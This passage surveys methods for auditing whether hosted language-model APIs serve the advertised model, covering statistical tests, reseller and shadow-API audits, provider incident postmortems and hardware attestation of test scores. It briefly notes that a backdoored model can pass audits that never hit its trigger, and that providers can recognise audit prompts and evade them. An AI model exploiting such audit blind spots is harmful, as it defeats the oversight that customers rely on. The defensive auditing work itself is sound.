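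A *fingerprint* identifies which known model an answer resembles. LLMmap, as Chauvin and colleagues describe it, sends handwritten questions and uses a classifier to pick the closest known model. Its designers wanted it to ignore small changes, so it is better suited to detecting a different model than a quantised version of the same one. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* instead uses requests for random digits or coin flips, because language models are poor at randomness and each is biased in its own way.

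### Why small changes escape

Cai and colleagues tested several of these methods under the same set of attacks. They trained classifiers on 10,000 texts from each of four models and 10,000 from each model's 8-bit version, using four different text encoders. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.65%, where guessing would give 50%. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier was about 98% accurate on unrelated models and about 80% accurate on models of different sizes from one family.

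Such a classifier judges one text at a time. If quantisation raises the probability of some word from 50% to 52%, no individual text will look different, although thousands of texts together would reveal the shift. A different model, however, phrases and lays out its answers differently, which can be visible in a single text.

Asking the model what it is does not help either. The models' answers named their family and developer, which quantisation does not change, but gave the correct size or precision less than 5% of the time. A system prompt telling a model that it was Meta's Llama usually made it identify itself as Llama. Benchmark scores were also too close to distinguish a model from its quantised version. On a large multiple-choice test, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 scored 78.17% and its 8-bit version scored 77.84%.

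The MMD test did little better on the 8-bit versions. For smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the quantised version. Gao and colleagues reported a much higher median power, but their figure also covers 4-bit weights and watermarks. The test had some power for larger models, but this fell to about 5%, the false-alarm rate, when only 20% of the answers came from the quantised version. Zhu and colleagues' results for 8-bit models broadly agree with Cai's.

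### When the provider swaps only some answers

The loss of power under partial substitution follows from the formula for the MMD. If a provider takes a fraction q of its answers from a substitute with distribution R, the service's distribution is

Q = (1 − q)P + qR

and its difference from the reference is Q − P = q(R − P). The MMD is a squared distance, so

MMD(P, Q) = q² × MMD(P, R)

In the coin example, a provider that swaps 10% of its answers returns "heads" 53% of the time, and the MMD falls from 0.18 under full substitution to 0.0018, a hundredth as much. For an honest service, the random error in the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of answers. An auditor therefore needs roughly 1/q² times as many answers to detect substitution of a fraction q of the answers with the same power as full substitution. If 250 answers are enough for full substitution, 10% substitution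 takes about 25,000. The 20% rate in Cai and colleagues' experiment takes about 25 times as many answers as full substitution. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar rule for their rank test, where the required sample size grows in inverse proportion to a squared distance.

The rule assumes that the evidence is an average over all the answers. An auditor can do better if some individual answers give the substitute away. Suppose a fraction t of the substitute's answers are of a kind that the reference model almost never produces. The chance that n answers include none of them is

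(1 − qt)^n

With t = 0.5, an auditor needs 5 answers for a 95% chance of detecting full substitution and 59 for 10% substitution. The number of answers needed grows roughly as 1/q, so it rises about twelvefold here instead of a hundredfold. But the reference model must produce an answer that triggers an alarm less than about once in 1,000 times to keep the false-alarm rate below 5% over 59 answers, and the auditor needs a large reference sample to establish that.

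*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* derives both rules and finds that many pairs of commercial models are close to the one that needs fewer requests. In one analysis, the audit distinguished honest services from partly substituted ones at substitution rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, using about 64, 32, 16 and 8 requests respectively. A stricter version with a fixed false-alarm threshold detected 30% substitution in 80 requests, with an average power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures leave out 54 of the 272 pairs, many of them close relatives whose random numbers look too much alike. A provider looking for a cheap substitute may well choose a close relative.

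### Honest services that differ from the reference

The tests described so far rely on the honest service having a single distribution of answers, but providers choose their own temperature, sampling limits, system prompt and penalties for repeated words, often without disclosing them. Any of these can change the answers enough to fail a sensitive test. Zhu and colleagues consider their test's sensitivity to temperature an advantage. It is useful if the certificate fixes the temperature, but it causes false alarms for a customer who only wants to check the model.

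A test can instead accept a range of honest settings. Gao and colleagues did this on a small scale by comparing each service with 32-bit and 16-bit versions of a model and rejecting the service only if it differed from both. This keeps false alarms within the limit but lowers the test's power.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, accept 16 to 19 settings. Their method, released in October 2026, uses the fact that an honest change of settings moves all the answers a little, while partial substitution adds a few very unusual ones. It scores each answer by running it through the reference model:

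z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. Suppose that at each of 30 positions the reference model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. A typical answer contains the rarer token about 3 times. An answer that contains it 9 times has a total surprisal 13.2 above the expected value. The standard deviation is 3.6, so z is about 3.7.

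Before counting unusual answers, API-TAIL corrects for the service's settings. It recomputes the scores at 151 temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the temperature that brings their total closest to zero. If the provider's only change is a higher temperature than the auditor expected, this removes most of the difference. The auditor then counts the answers with z above 3. To set the alarm threshold, the auditor simulates audits of the reference model under every accepted setting and uses the highest threshold that results. In the four main experiments, this allowed 5 to 8 unusual answers out of 200.

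Mei and colleagues tested two open models on 26 ordinary commercial endpoints. The table gives the power to detect one close relative of each model with 200 requests, and the highest false-alarm rate on any of these endpoints.

| Advertised model and answer length | Substitute | 5% swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 30 tokens | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 3.5% |
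| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 400 tokens | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B, up to 30 tokens | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.29 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, up to 400 tokens | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.9% |

Across all 16 combinations of substitute and answer type, the median power at 10% substitution was 0.99. When Mei and colleagues adapted the MMD and rank tests to accept the same range of settings, neither detected 10% substitution at all in the short-answer experiments. Without the correction for temperature, API-TAIL's power dropped to zero in three of the four experiments.

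The results also depend on which settings the auditor includes as accepted. When the team left out the penalties for repeated words, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 27% on short answers. One endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, even though the accepted settings included a default system prompt. With long answers, API-TAIL detected substitution by the previous release of the Qwen model, served from its developer's platform, at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers swapped.

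API-TAIL's accepted settings also include 8-bit and some 4-bit weights, and endpoints with 4-bit floating-point weights passed almost every audit on short answers. That suits a customer worried about getting a different model. If the certificate covers only the 16-bit version, the auditor would have to remove quantised versions from the accepted settings and recalibrate the test, which still might not detect them.

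### Recognisable questions and long conversations

Tian (2026) found in *Contagious Fingerprints* that a simple text classifier could recognise nearly all random-number requests and identity questions, so a dishonest provider could answer them with the genuine model. API-TAIL and the rank test avoid this by using ordinary prompts.

Testing with ordinary prompts is harder in a long conversation, because a model's answers depend on what came before. A model that takes over a conversation from another picks up some of the first model's style. A classifier identified a DeepSeek model presented as Claude Sonnet 97% of the time in the DeepSeek model's own conversations, but only 72% of the time when it continued a conversation that Sonnet had begun.

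A genuine model's answers can also change with the preceding conversation. Google's Gemma-3-27B chose 3 in 94% of cases when asked for a random digit in a fresh conversation, but chose 7 in 77% of cases after a long one. An auditor with reference answers only from fresh conversations would have flagged the genuine Gemma every time and the genuine Sonnet 28% of the time. The MMD test, used in the same way, rejected each of nine genuine models in at least 55% of trials.

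Tian's method, LINEUP, therefore collects the reference answers from the same conversation. At each turn under audit, the auditor sends the full history to the official model several times and ranks the service's reply among the answers, much as in Zhu and colleagues' test. A single turn with four reference answers gives little evidence, because a reply from the official model has a one-in-five chance of ranking last. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test can detect at most 25% of substituted replies, whatever the substitute. LINEUP therefore combines the ranks from several turns. After four turns and 16 reference calls, it detected 81% of substituted conversations across six pairs of models, with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. The reference calls cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. The auditor has to use the same sampling settings and reasoning effort as the service.

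### Closed models

LINEUP also works for closed models, whose weights aren't public, because it needs only access to the developer's official service. *KBF* (2026) uses the same kind of access to audit resellers. It asks about facts at the edge of what the advertised model knows, where other models tend to answer differently. It detected all 155 substitutions in a test on 16 commercial endpoints and rejected none of 16 genuine ones. Tian's simplified version flagged 97% of substitutes that had taken over a conversation and 3% of honest models. KBF can't be used with every model because the auditor must first find enough facts that the model recalls consistently, and Tian found only six for one open model.

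A developer's official service is a useful reference for checking a reseller, but not for checking the developer, because the reference changes if the developer quietly replaces the model. A certifier could instead keep answers from the day of the certification tests and compare later answers with them, provided that the settings and prompts stay the same.

A developer willing to cooperate could make its models easier to recognise. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, give each approved model a secret list of tokens and train a small add-on that makes the model use them more often when it summarises its reasoning for the user. The auditor counts these tokens and computes

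Z = (count − expected count) / standard deviation

using values measured earlier on the approved model. The answer itself has no watermark, so the test covers only the summary. A provider that writes summaries with the approved model and answers with another could pass.

### Reading a pass or a failure

A failed test means the service's answers differ from the reference answers by more than chance would usually produce. It doesn't identify the cause, which may be a substitute model, a system prompt, a temperature setting or a missing space. Gao and colleagues' test flagged a number of commercial endpoints (see the next section). Such a flag is a reason to question the provider rather than proof of fraud.

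The chance that a failed test indicates substitution also depends on how common substitution is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 services swap models, and an auditor checks all 1,000 using a test with LINEUP's measured error rates. The test would catch about 41 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 53 of the 950 honest services, so fewer than half of the flagged services would have swapped models. Repeating the test on the flagged services would clear most of those that failed by chance, but an honest service that failed because of unusual settings would fail again.

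A pass rules out only differences that the test had the power to detect, on the kinds of prompts the auditor sent and at the time of the test. The auditor can sometimes calculate how much substitution a pass rules out. If half of a substitute's answers would reveal it and none of 200 randomly chosen answers does, the auditor can be 95% confident that the provider swaps fewer than about 3% of answers for that substitute. API-TAIL almost never caught the older Qwen release, so passing that test is very weak evidence that the provider isn't using that release as a substitute.

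A pass also doesn't show that the weights are the certified ones. The two-weight classifier with its weights doubled would pass any test of its answers. That change is harmless, but a model with a newly planted backdoor can also pass if none of the auditor's prompts contains the trigger. Sampling more answers to the same prompts won't reveal the backdoor.

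## What audits and incident reports show about deployed services

Since 2024, researchers have run such tests on commercial services, and some companies have published accounts of faults in their own services. An audit can measure how far a service departs from a reference, but it rarely establishes why. The companies' accounts give causes, but they come from the companies responsible for the faults.

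### Llama models at nine companies

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues carried out the first audit of this kind on 31 endpoints at nine companies serving four of Meta's Llama models. Each endpoint continued 25 passages from Wikipedia, about ten times each. The smaller models also received 20 coding tasks and 20 chat requests. The team ran every test on ten sets of answers, and an endpoint failed if it was rejected in at least half of the runs. A single run had a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, so an honest service would rarely fail by chance. Every test cost less than a dollar.

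Eleven endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, and one each from Fireworks AI and Replicate. Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed on all four models, and Anyscale passed on the only one it offered. Percy Liang, a member of the team, co-founded Together AI. The team discloses this in the paper and states that it shared nothing with any provider before publication.

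The number of failures found depended on the choice of prompts. Three of the 11 failures appeared only with coding tasks or chat requests. The team never sent these to the larger models, so some of the larger models that passed might have failed with them.

A large difference in outputs does not necessarily mean that a service is running a different model. The outputs of Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Perplexity's outputs were unusually repetitive. All three of its published continuations of a passage about a book give the same publisher and year, while those from Meta's weights vary. A service running the genuine weights would produce this pattern if it ignored the requested temperature and used a lower one.

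Only two of the nine companies disclosed optimisations that could alter the answers. One was Together AI, which said it used quantisation and still passed every test. This fits the weak results against 8-bit versions in the previous section.

### A developer checks its vendors

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, releases its weights openly and tests how well other companies serve them. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), it told customers that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across vendors and that they had no easy way to check. Its benchmark focuses on tool calls, the structured requests a model sends to have other software run a search or open a file. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the check sends Moonshot's prompts to a vendor and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's official service.

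vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how badly a service can do on this benchmark with the right weights. An engineer downloaded Kimi K2 and ran it on vLLM, the serving program mentioned earlier. Moonshot's official service had made 1,286 valid tool calls in 4,000 requests, with no malformed ones. The engineer's first attempt produced 218.

The engineer traced the failures to three faults in the software around the model:

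- vLLM dropped a setting that Kimi's prompt template needed. Prompts therefore ended without the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continued the text instead of answering.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a small data structure, and the template pasted that structure's code into the prompt.
- The program that reads tool calls threw away valid ones if their labels were in a slightly different format.

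After repairs to the prompt formatting, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. More than 300 calls still failed, some because the model called a tool that the request didn't offer. Moonshot's official service takes two steps that aren't part of the published weights. It prevents such calls with an extra program that restricts the model to the tools offered, and it corrects the labels of earlier tool calls before the model reads them.

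A hash check on the weights would have passed throughout. Moonshot's fix also changed a configuration file that it distributes with the model, so the corrected version would have failed a check against the old file's hash. A certificate for Kimi's tool calling would therefore have to cover the serving software as well as the model files. Otherwise, it would apply to a system that most vendors don't run.

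Moonshot later widened its checks. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, released with the Kimi K2.6 model, reports that users had complained about odd benchmark scores and that wrong sampling settings caused a significant portion of them. Moonshot then set fixed temperature and top-p values on its own service. It later found subtler differences between its service and third-party ones, which it calls "widespread", though it gives no figures for individual vendors.

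Moonshot's new suite first checks that a vendor enforces the required settings. It then tests image processing, tool calls and coding, and includes long maths problems meant to expose caching bugs and quantisation damage that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot competes with the vendors it tests, and its own service supplies the baseline. But it has published all the tests except the coding one, so a vendor that disagrees with a result can rerun most of them.

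### Shadow APIs and gateways

In some countries, customers can't buy access to closed models from the developers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied the resellers that serve these customers. They define a *shadow API* as a service that sells indirect access to closed models, bypasses the developer's regional restrictions and doesn't document where its own access comes from.

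To find such services, the team started with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. Ninety-two of them used a language-model API, and 21 of those 92 used a shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for the shadow APIs' web addresses and found 17 services, which appeared in 187 papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed venues. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

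The team then tested eight models on each of three services, labelled A, E and H, between September and December 2025. They used LLMmap, the fingerprinting method from the previous section, to find which known model each of the 24 endpoints most resembled. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but less closely than usual.

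Zhang and colleagues distinguish between an endpoint that behaves differently and one that runs a different model. Lower accuracy, changed refusals or erratic response times establish only different behaviour. They report evidence of a different model only when the fingerprint matches a specific alternative, and they regard even this as support rather than proof. They also make no claim about the operator's intent. Their results include almost every combination of the two:

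| Advertised model and service | Model the fingerprint matched | Accuracy compared with the official service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, E | GPT-5-mini | 1 point higher on graduate-level science |
| Gemini-2.5-flash, A, E and H | Gemini-2.5-flash | about 47 points lower on medical questions |
| Gemini-2.5-pro, A | Gemini-2.5-pro | 40 points lower on competition maths |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner, A | DeepSeek-Chat | 39 points lower on competition maths |
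| GPT-5, A and E | GLM-4-9B | 2 to 8 points lower on competition maths |

On MedQA, a set of questions modeled on the US medical licensing exam, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% on Google's own service and about 37% on all three shadow APIs, although its fingerprint matched every time. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the shadow APIs ran the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or sharply limited. All three gave the same answers as Google's service between 49.57% and 49.65% of the time, which suggests a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier or the same software fault. Eleven of the 17 services run on open-source resale programs, mostly one program and its derivative.

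Gemini-2.5-pro on service A lost 40 points but still passed two identity tests, so an auditor who relied on either test would have approved the service. Its fingerprint matched, and the MMD test found no significant difference between its answers to the maths problems and the official ones.

The fingerprint matched the endpoints advertised as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, an open model with only nine billion weights, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that so small a model should have lost far more accuracy. When they ran Qwen2.5-7B, a similarly small model, on the same problems, it solved 3% of them. The answers may have come from a stronger model that wasn't on LLMmap's list. The fingerprint is reasonable evidence that the endpoints weren't serving GPT-5 as OpenAI does, but weak evidence that they were serving GLM-4-9B.

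In seven of the 11 mismatches, the service matched another model from the same developer. Two of these matched a larger model than the customer had ordered (GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, and GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini), so saving money is an unlikely motive. A mismatch between DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-Chat could come from a setting, because they are the thinking and non-thinking modes of DeepSeek's service. The clearest signs of a cheaper substitute are the four matches with small open models from other developers, but two of those are the doubtful GPT-5 cases.

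The 11 failures are unlikely to be due to chance alone. In a trial on endpoints whose models the team knew, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. With a 3% false-alarm rate, fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints would be expected to fail. But the trial used only three substitutes, all of which LLMmap could already recognize, so it didn't measure accuracy on unfamiliar models or under unusual settings.

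The differences affect research on safety as well as accuracy. When tested with one method of tricking models into harmful answers, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness on the official service and about 0.67 on the shadow APIs. A researcher who tested the model through a shadow API would have concluded that it was safer than it is. Paying more offers no obvious protection. The team found no relation between price and lost accuracy, though with 24 endpoints it could have detected only a strong one.

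*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) audited ten gateways, which sell access to many companies' models through a single account. The researchers trained a classifier on the official services to recognise each model from features such as the correctness, length and structure of its answers. The classifier attributed 97% of the official GPT-5's answers to GPT-5. For the nine gateways that offered the model, that share ranged from 13% to 97%, and for three it was below half.

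The classifier behind these shares uses correctness and length, so a gateway that cut answers short or reduced the model's reasoning could score badly even with the genuine GPT-5. The shares therefore don't measure how many requests a gateway sent to another model, and Lin and colleagues describe substitution as a possibility. Some of their other findings are more direct. One gateway charged 62.8% more for GPT-4o than its own published prices and token counts implied. Another passed fewer than half of the memory checks in a 25-turn conversation with GPT-4o, while the official service passed all of them. A weaker model or a hidden limit on conversation length could explain the failed checks.

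None of these audits estimates how common such problems are in the market. Gao and colleagues tested well-known hosts. Zhang and colleagues chose three services that were popular and publicly accessible and that offered enough models, so they don't extend their results to the other 14. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a measurement study of companies that host open models, also describes its data as a sample, not a census. It includes the time of measurement in its definition of a service, along with the provider, price, context limit and reliability.

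### Changes between audits

An audit's findings cover only the period when the auditor was collecting answers. Four of the 17 shadow APIs had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished their paper, and a service that stays open can change without notice. Chauvin and colleagues looked for such changes by applying the log-probability method from the previous section hourly to 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months in 2025.

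The team found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Nobody outside the providers knew when real changes had occurred, so the team set a strict threshold, reporting a change only when the difference between one day's values and the next was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's usual level. Smaller changes would have gone unreported. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with open weights, whose users might have expected the most stability.

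The monitoring covered a combined 42.8 years of service across all endpoints and found an average of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at this rate, an endpoint would have a 93% chance of going a month without one and a 42% chance of going a year. Rates differed widely between providers. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, during which the average rate would have produced about six.

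The causes are mostly unknown. In one case the words changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which probably means the provider had superficially changed the tokenizer. When the team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Such changes can happen without replacing the model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes substitution from drift, in which the configuration behind a model's name changes but the provider still considers it the same model. After drift, a provider can truthfully deny having swapped the model, even though earlier test results no longer apply.

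### Incidents the companies explained

xAI and Anthropic have explained some changes in their own services. None of the accounts summarised here blames altered weights.

| Incident | Dates | Check most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok: unauthorised system prompt | 14 May 2025, for a few hours | Identity, if it covers the system prompt |
| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | Identity, on the server that handled the request |
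| Claude: out-of-place characters in answers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Execution |
| Claude: likeliest token dropped | late August to 12 September 2025 | Execution |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Identity, if it covers settings |
| Claude Code: earlier reasoning deleted | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Identity, if it covers the product's code |
| Claude Code: limits on answer length | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Identity, if it covers the system prompt |

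**Grok's system prompt.** On 14 May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one from a baseball podcast about a player's statistics. The replies were public, so users and journalists saw the problem before xAI explained it. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) quotes the company's statement that an unauthorised change to the prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI admitted the change had bypassed its review process and promised additional checks.

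An execution check would have passed, because the model was correctly processing the prompt it received. Comparing the prompt's hash with that of the approved prompt would have exposed the change immediately. xAI has since posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub (The Decoder, 2025). Outsiders can now read the approved text, but they still need an attestation or similar evidence that the running service uses it.

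Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025, including the one in May, in which a modified system prompt reached users on X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. After Grok posted offensive replies in July, xAI removed a directive from the chatbot's instructions, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). If a company itself approves a harmful prompt, comparing the deployed prompt with the company's latest approved version will not reveal the problem, so the deployed prompt has to be compared with the version that the certifier tested.

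**Three bugs in serving Claude.** Users began to report worse answers from Anthropic's Claude models in early August 2025. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic says it couldn't at first distinguish these reports from ordinary complaints and began investigating only in late August, as the reports became more frequent. It found three separate bugs.

The first bug sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8% of requests, but a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers raised this to 16% in the worst hour. During this period, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic doesn't specify whether those servers differed in anything besides their configuration.

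Attestation could have revealed the wrong configuration, but only in a report from the server that handled the affected request. At the initial rate of 0.8% of requests, an auditor who checked 100 independent requests would have missed the bug 45% of the time (0.992^100). To be independent, the requests would have had to come from separate conversations, because later messages usually went to the same server as earlier ones.

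The second bug came from a faulty configuration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. The third began with a rounding problem. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 it replaced the workaround with what it thought was a proper fix, and this exposed a different fault, in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

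Re-running a sample of answers on a trusted copy of the model, with an exact version of the sampling step, would have had a good chance of detecting both bugs. A Thai word in an English sentence would receive an extreme score in a test such as Token-DiFR. Only Anthropic could have run this test, since Claude's weights are secret. The code would have passed a check against the latest approved release, because Anthropic had approved the faulty changes.

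Anthropic's behaviour checks missed all three bugs. One reason, the company says, is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so they barely change its benchmark scores. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where errors had occurred. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and committed to running them continuously on the systems that serve customers. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) notes that the company had previously reported bugs that affected two of its Opus models for 56.5 hours.

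**Changes to Claude Code.** Anthropic traced the spring 2026 complaints about Claude Code's quality to three changes in the product. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that the weights were unaffected, while Anthropic says this only of its API and inference layer. A cryptographic proof for any of the affected answers could still have been valid.

The first change was deliberate and announced in the product. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses made the program appear frozen. In its own tests, medium effort had produced only slightly worse results. Users found Claude Code less intelligent, and most of them kept the default, so Anthropic reversed the change after 34 days. A test score obtained at high effort would not have described the performance these users were getting.

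The second was a bug in Claude Code. When a user returned to a conversation after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to reduce processing. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so the model's input no longer included the reasons for its earlier choices. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause. An execution check would have shown that the model processed its input correctly. A customer would have had to compare that input with the full conversation to notice the missing reasoning.

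The third change was an instruction in the system prompt that limited most final answers to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a wider range of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days. It now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to the system prompt.

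Outsiders can't confirm most of this. Fortune (2026) quotes a user who accused Anthropic of denying the problems until it had to admit them. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models and doesn't reduce quality when demand is high. A lawsuit over Claude's degradation is pending, and its claims are still allegations. A company that publishes a detailed account looks worse than one that has the same faults and publishes nothing, so the number of known incidents is a poor guide to which services are stable. Independent monitoring could settle some of these disputes by showing when a service changed, but none of the 189 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues tracked belonged to Anthropic.

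## Attested and proved test results

A customer who has confirmed a model's hash still has to trust its reported test score. If the certificate gives a toxicity rate of 2.4%, the customer can't tell whether that figure came from testing those weights or from a report on another version. *Property attestation* puts the score in the same signed statement as the hash. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* traces the idea to a 2004 proposal to attest properties of ordinary software.

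### A score signed by the machine that ran the test

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) considers a case in which the developer, the auditor and the cloud company whose machine must run the test don't trust one another. The developer won't show the auditor its weights, and the auditor won't show the developer its questions, so the paper proposes running the model and the test together inside a TEE.

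The developer and the auditor each check the TEE's attestation, then encrypt their material so that only this TEE can read it. The developer sends the weights, and the auditor sends the questions and the program that runs and marks the test. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the model's code and the marking program from interfering with anything else, and produces a single overall score. The hardware then signs a statement that ties together

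hash(model), hash(questions and marking program), score

and the TEE publishes it in a public log and shuts down.

A second TEE answers customers' prompts. It downloads the statement from the log, hashes whatever model the developer loads, and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the statement. A customer sends an encrypted prompt and gets back the answer with an attestation covering the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the score. If a model with a good score gives a harmful answer, the customer can show this attestation to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

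Schnabl and colleagues describe the score as bound to the two hashes, but their pseudocode signs only the hashes and publishes the score beside them. Someone could change the score without invalidating the signature, so an implementation would need to correct this.

An outsider also learns little about a secret test from its hash. The auditor and the regulator agree on the questions beforehand, and everyone else has to trust that they chose sensible ones. Outsiders must also trust the hardware's maker. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several makers' hardware so that readers can choose which attestation to believe, but breaking any one of the TEEs would then expose both the weights and the questions.

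### Auditing a smaller copy

The prototype ran Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU. It used 500 prompts from each of three public tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (user messages, including attempts to provoke toxic replies).

| Setup | Weights | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU score | Toxic replies |
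|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 4-bit | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 4-bit | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 4-bit | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| No enclave, L40S GPU | 16-bit | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The enclave roughly doubled the cost of running the model on a CPU, to about 48 times the cost on a GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the GPU cost is for a CPU outside the enclave.

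Because the enclave has limited memory, a TEE can optionally quantise the full weights first and sign a statement containing the hashes of both versions. The audit then runs on the quantised model, and the developer may serve the full model to customers based on that score.

This assumes that the quantised model's score is a good estimate of the full model's. In the table, the full model scored 7.5 percentage points higher on MMLU than the quantised model in the enclave, although their context sizes also differed. Even models with similar average scores can give different answers to individual prompts.

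A dishonest developer could exploit quantisation, because many different sets of full weights round to the same quantised file. Suppose a TEE rounds a classifier's weights of 2.4 and −1.4 to 2 and −1, the weights of the classifier from the first section. For the applicant (4, 7), the rounded classifier computes 8 − 7 = 1 and approves, while the full one computes 9.6 − 9.8 = −0.2 and refuses. The attestation still correctly records that the rounded classifier came from the full one. An auditor can avoid the problem by certifying only the quantised model, or by using hardware large enough to run the full one.

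### Attesting data, training and evaluation

Laminator (2025), from Asokan's group, runs each operation inside an Intel SGX enclave, an older kind of TEE that protects a single program, and signs hashes of the operation's inputs and outputs. It can attest four things: how an attribute such as sex is distributed in a dataset, that a model came from particular training data and settings, that a model got a particular score on a test set, and that a model gave a particular answer. A developer can assemble these attestations into a model card, the summary sheet that often accompanies a published model, and add ordinary certificates for facts that no computation can establish.

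Laminator added at most 0.35% to the running time of an evaluation, according to Asokan. But the models were small classifiers for census records, photographs of faces and film reviews, and SGX can't use a GPU.

*PAL\*M*, released in January 2026, moves the approach to Intel TDX and NVIDIA's H100 GPU so that it can handle language models. It adds attestations for preparing data, fine-tuning, quantisation and whole chat sessions. A verifier can link these attestations by matching hashes. If the model produced by an attested fine-tuning run has the same hash as the model tested in an attested evaluation, the score belongs to the fine-tuned model.

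Large datasets stay on a disk outside the TEE, where the machine's operator could alter a record after the TEE has hashed the file. The TEE therefore hashes each record as it reads it. Training programs read records in random order, so an ordinary running hash would give a different result each time. *PAL\*M* instead multiplies the records' hashes together and keeps the remainder after division by a 2,048-bit prime. For example, with the smaller prime 101 and three records whose hashes are 7, 12 and 30, the product is 2,520 and the remainder is 96, whatever the order. If someone alters the second record and its hash becomes 13, the remainder changes to 3. Each hash also covers the record's position, so the operator can't swap two records unnoticed.

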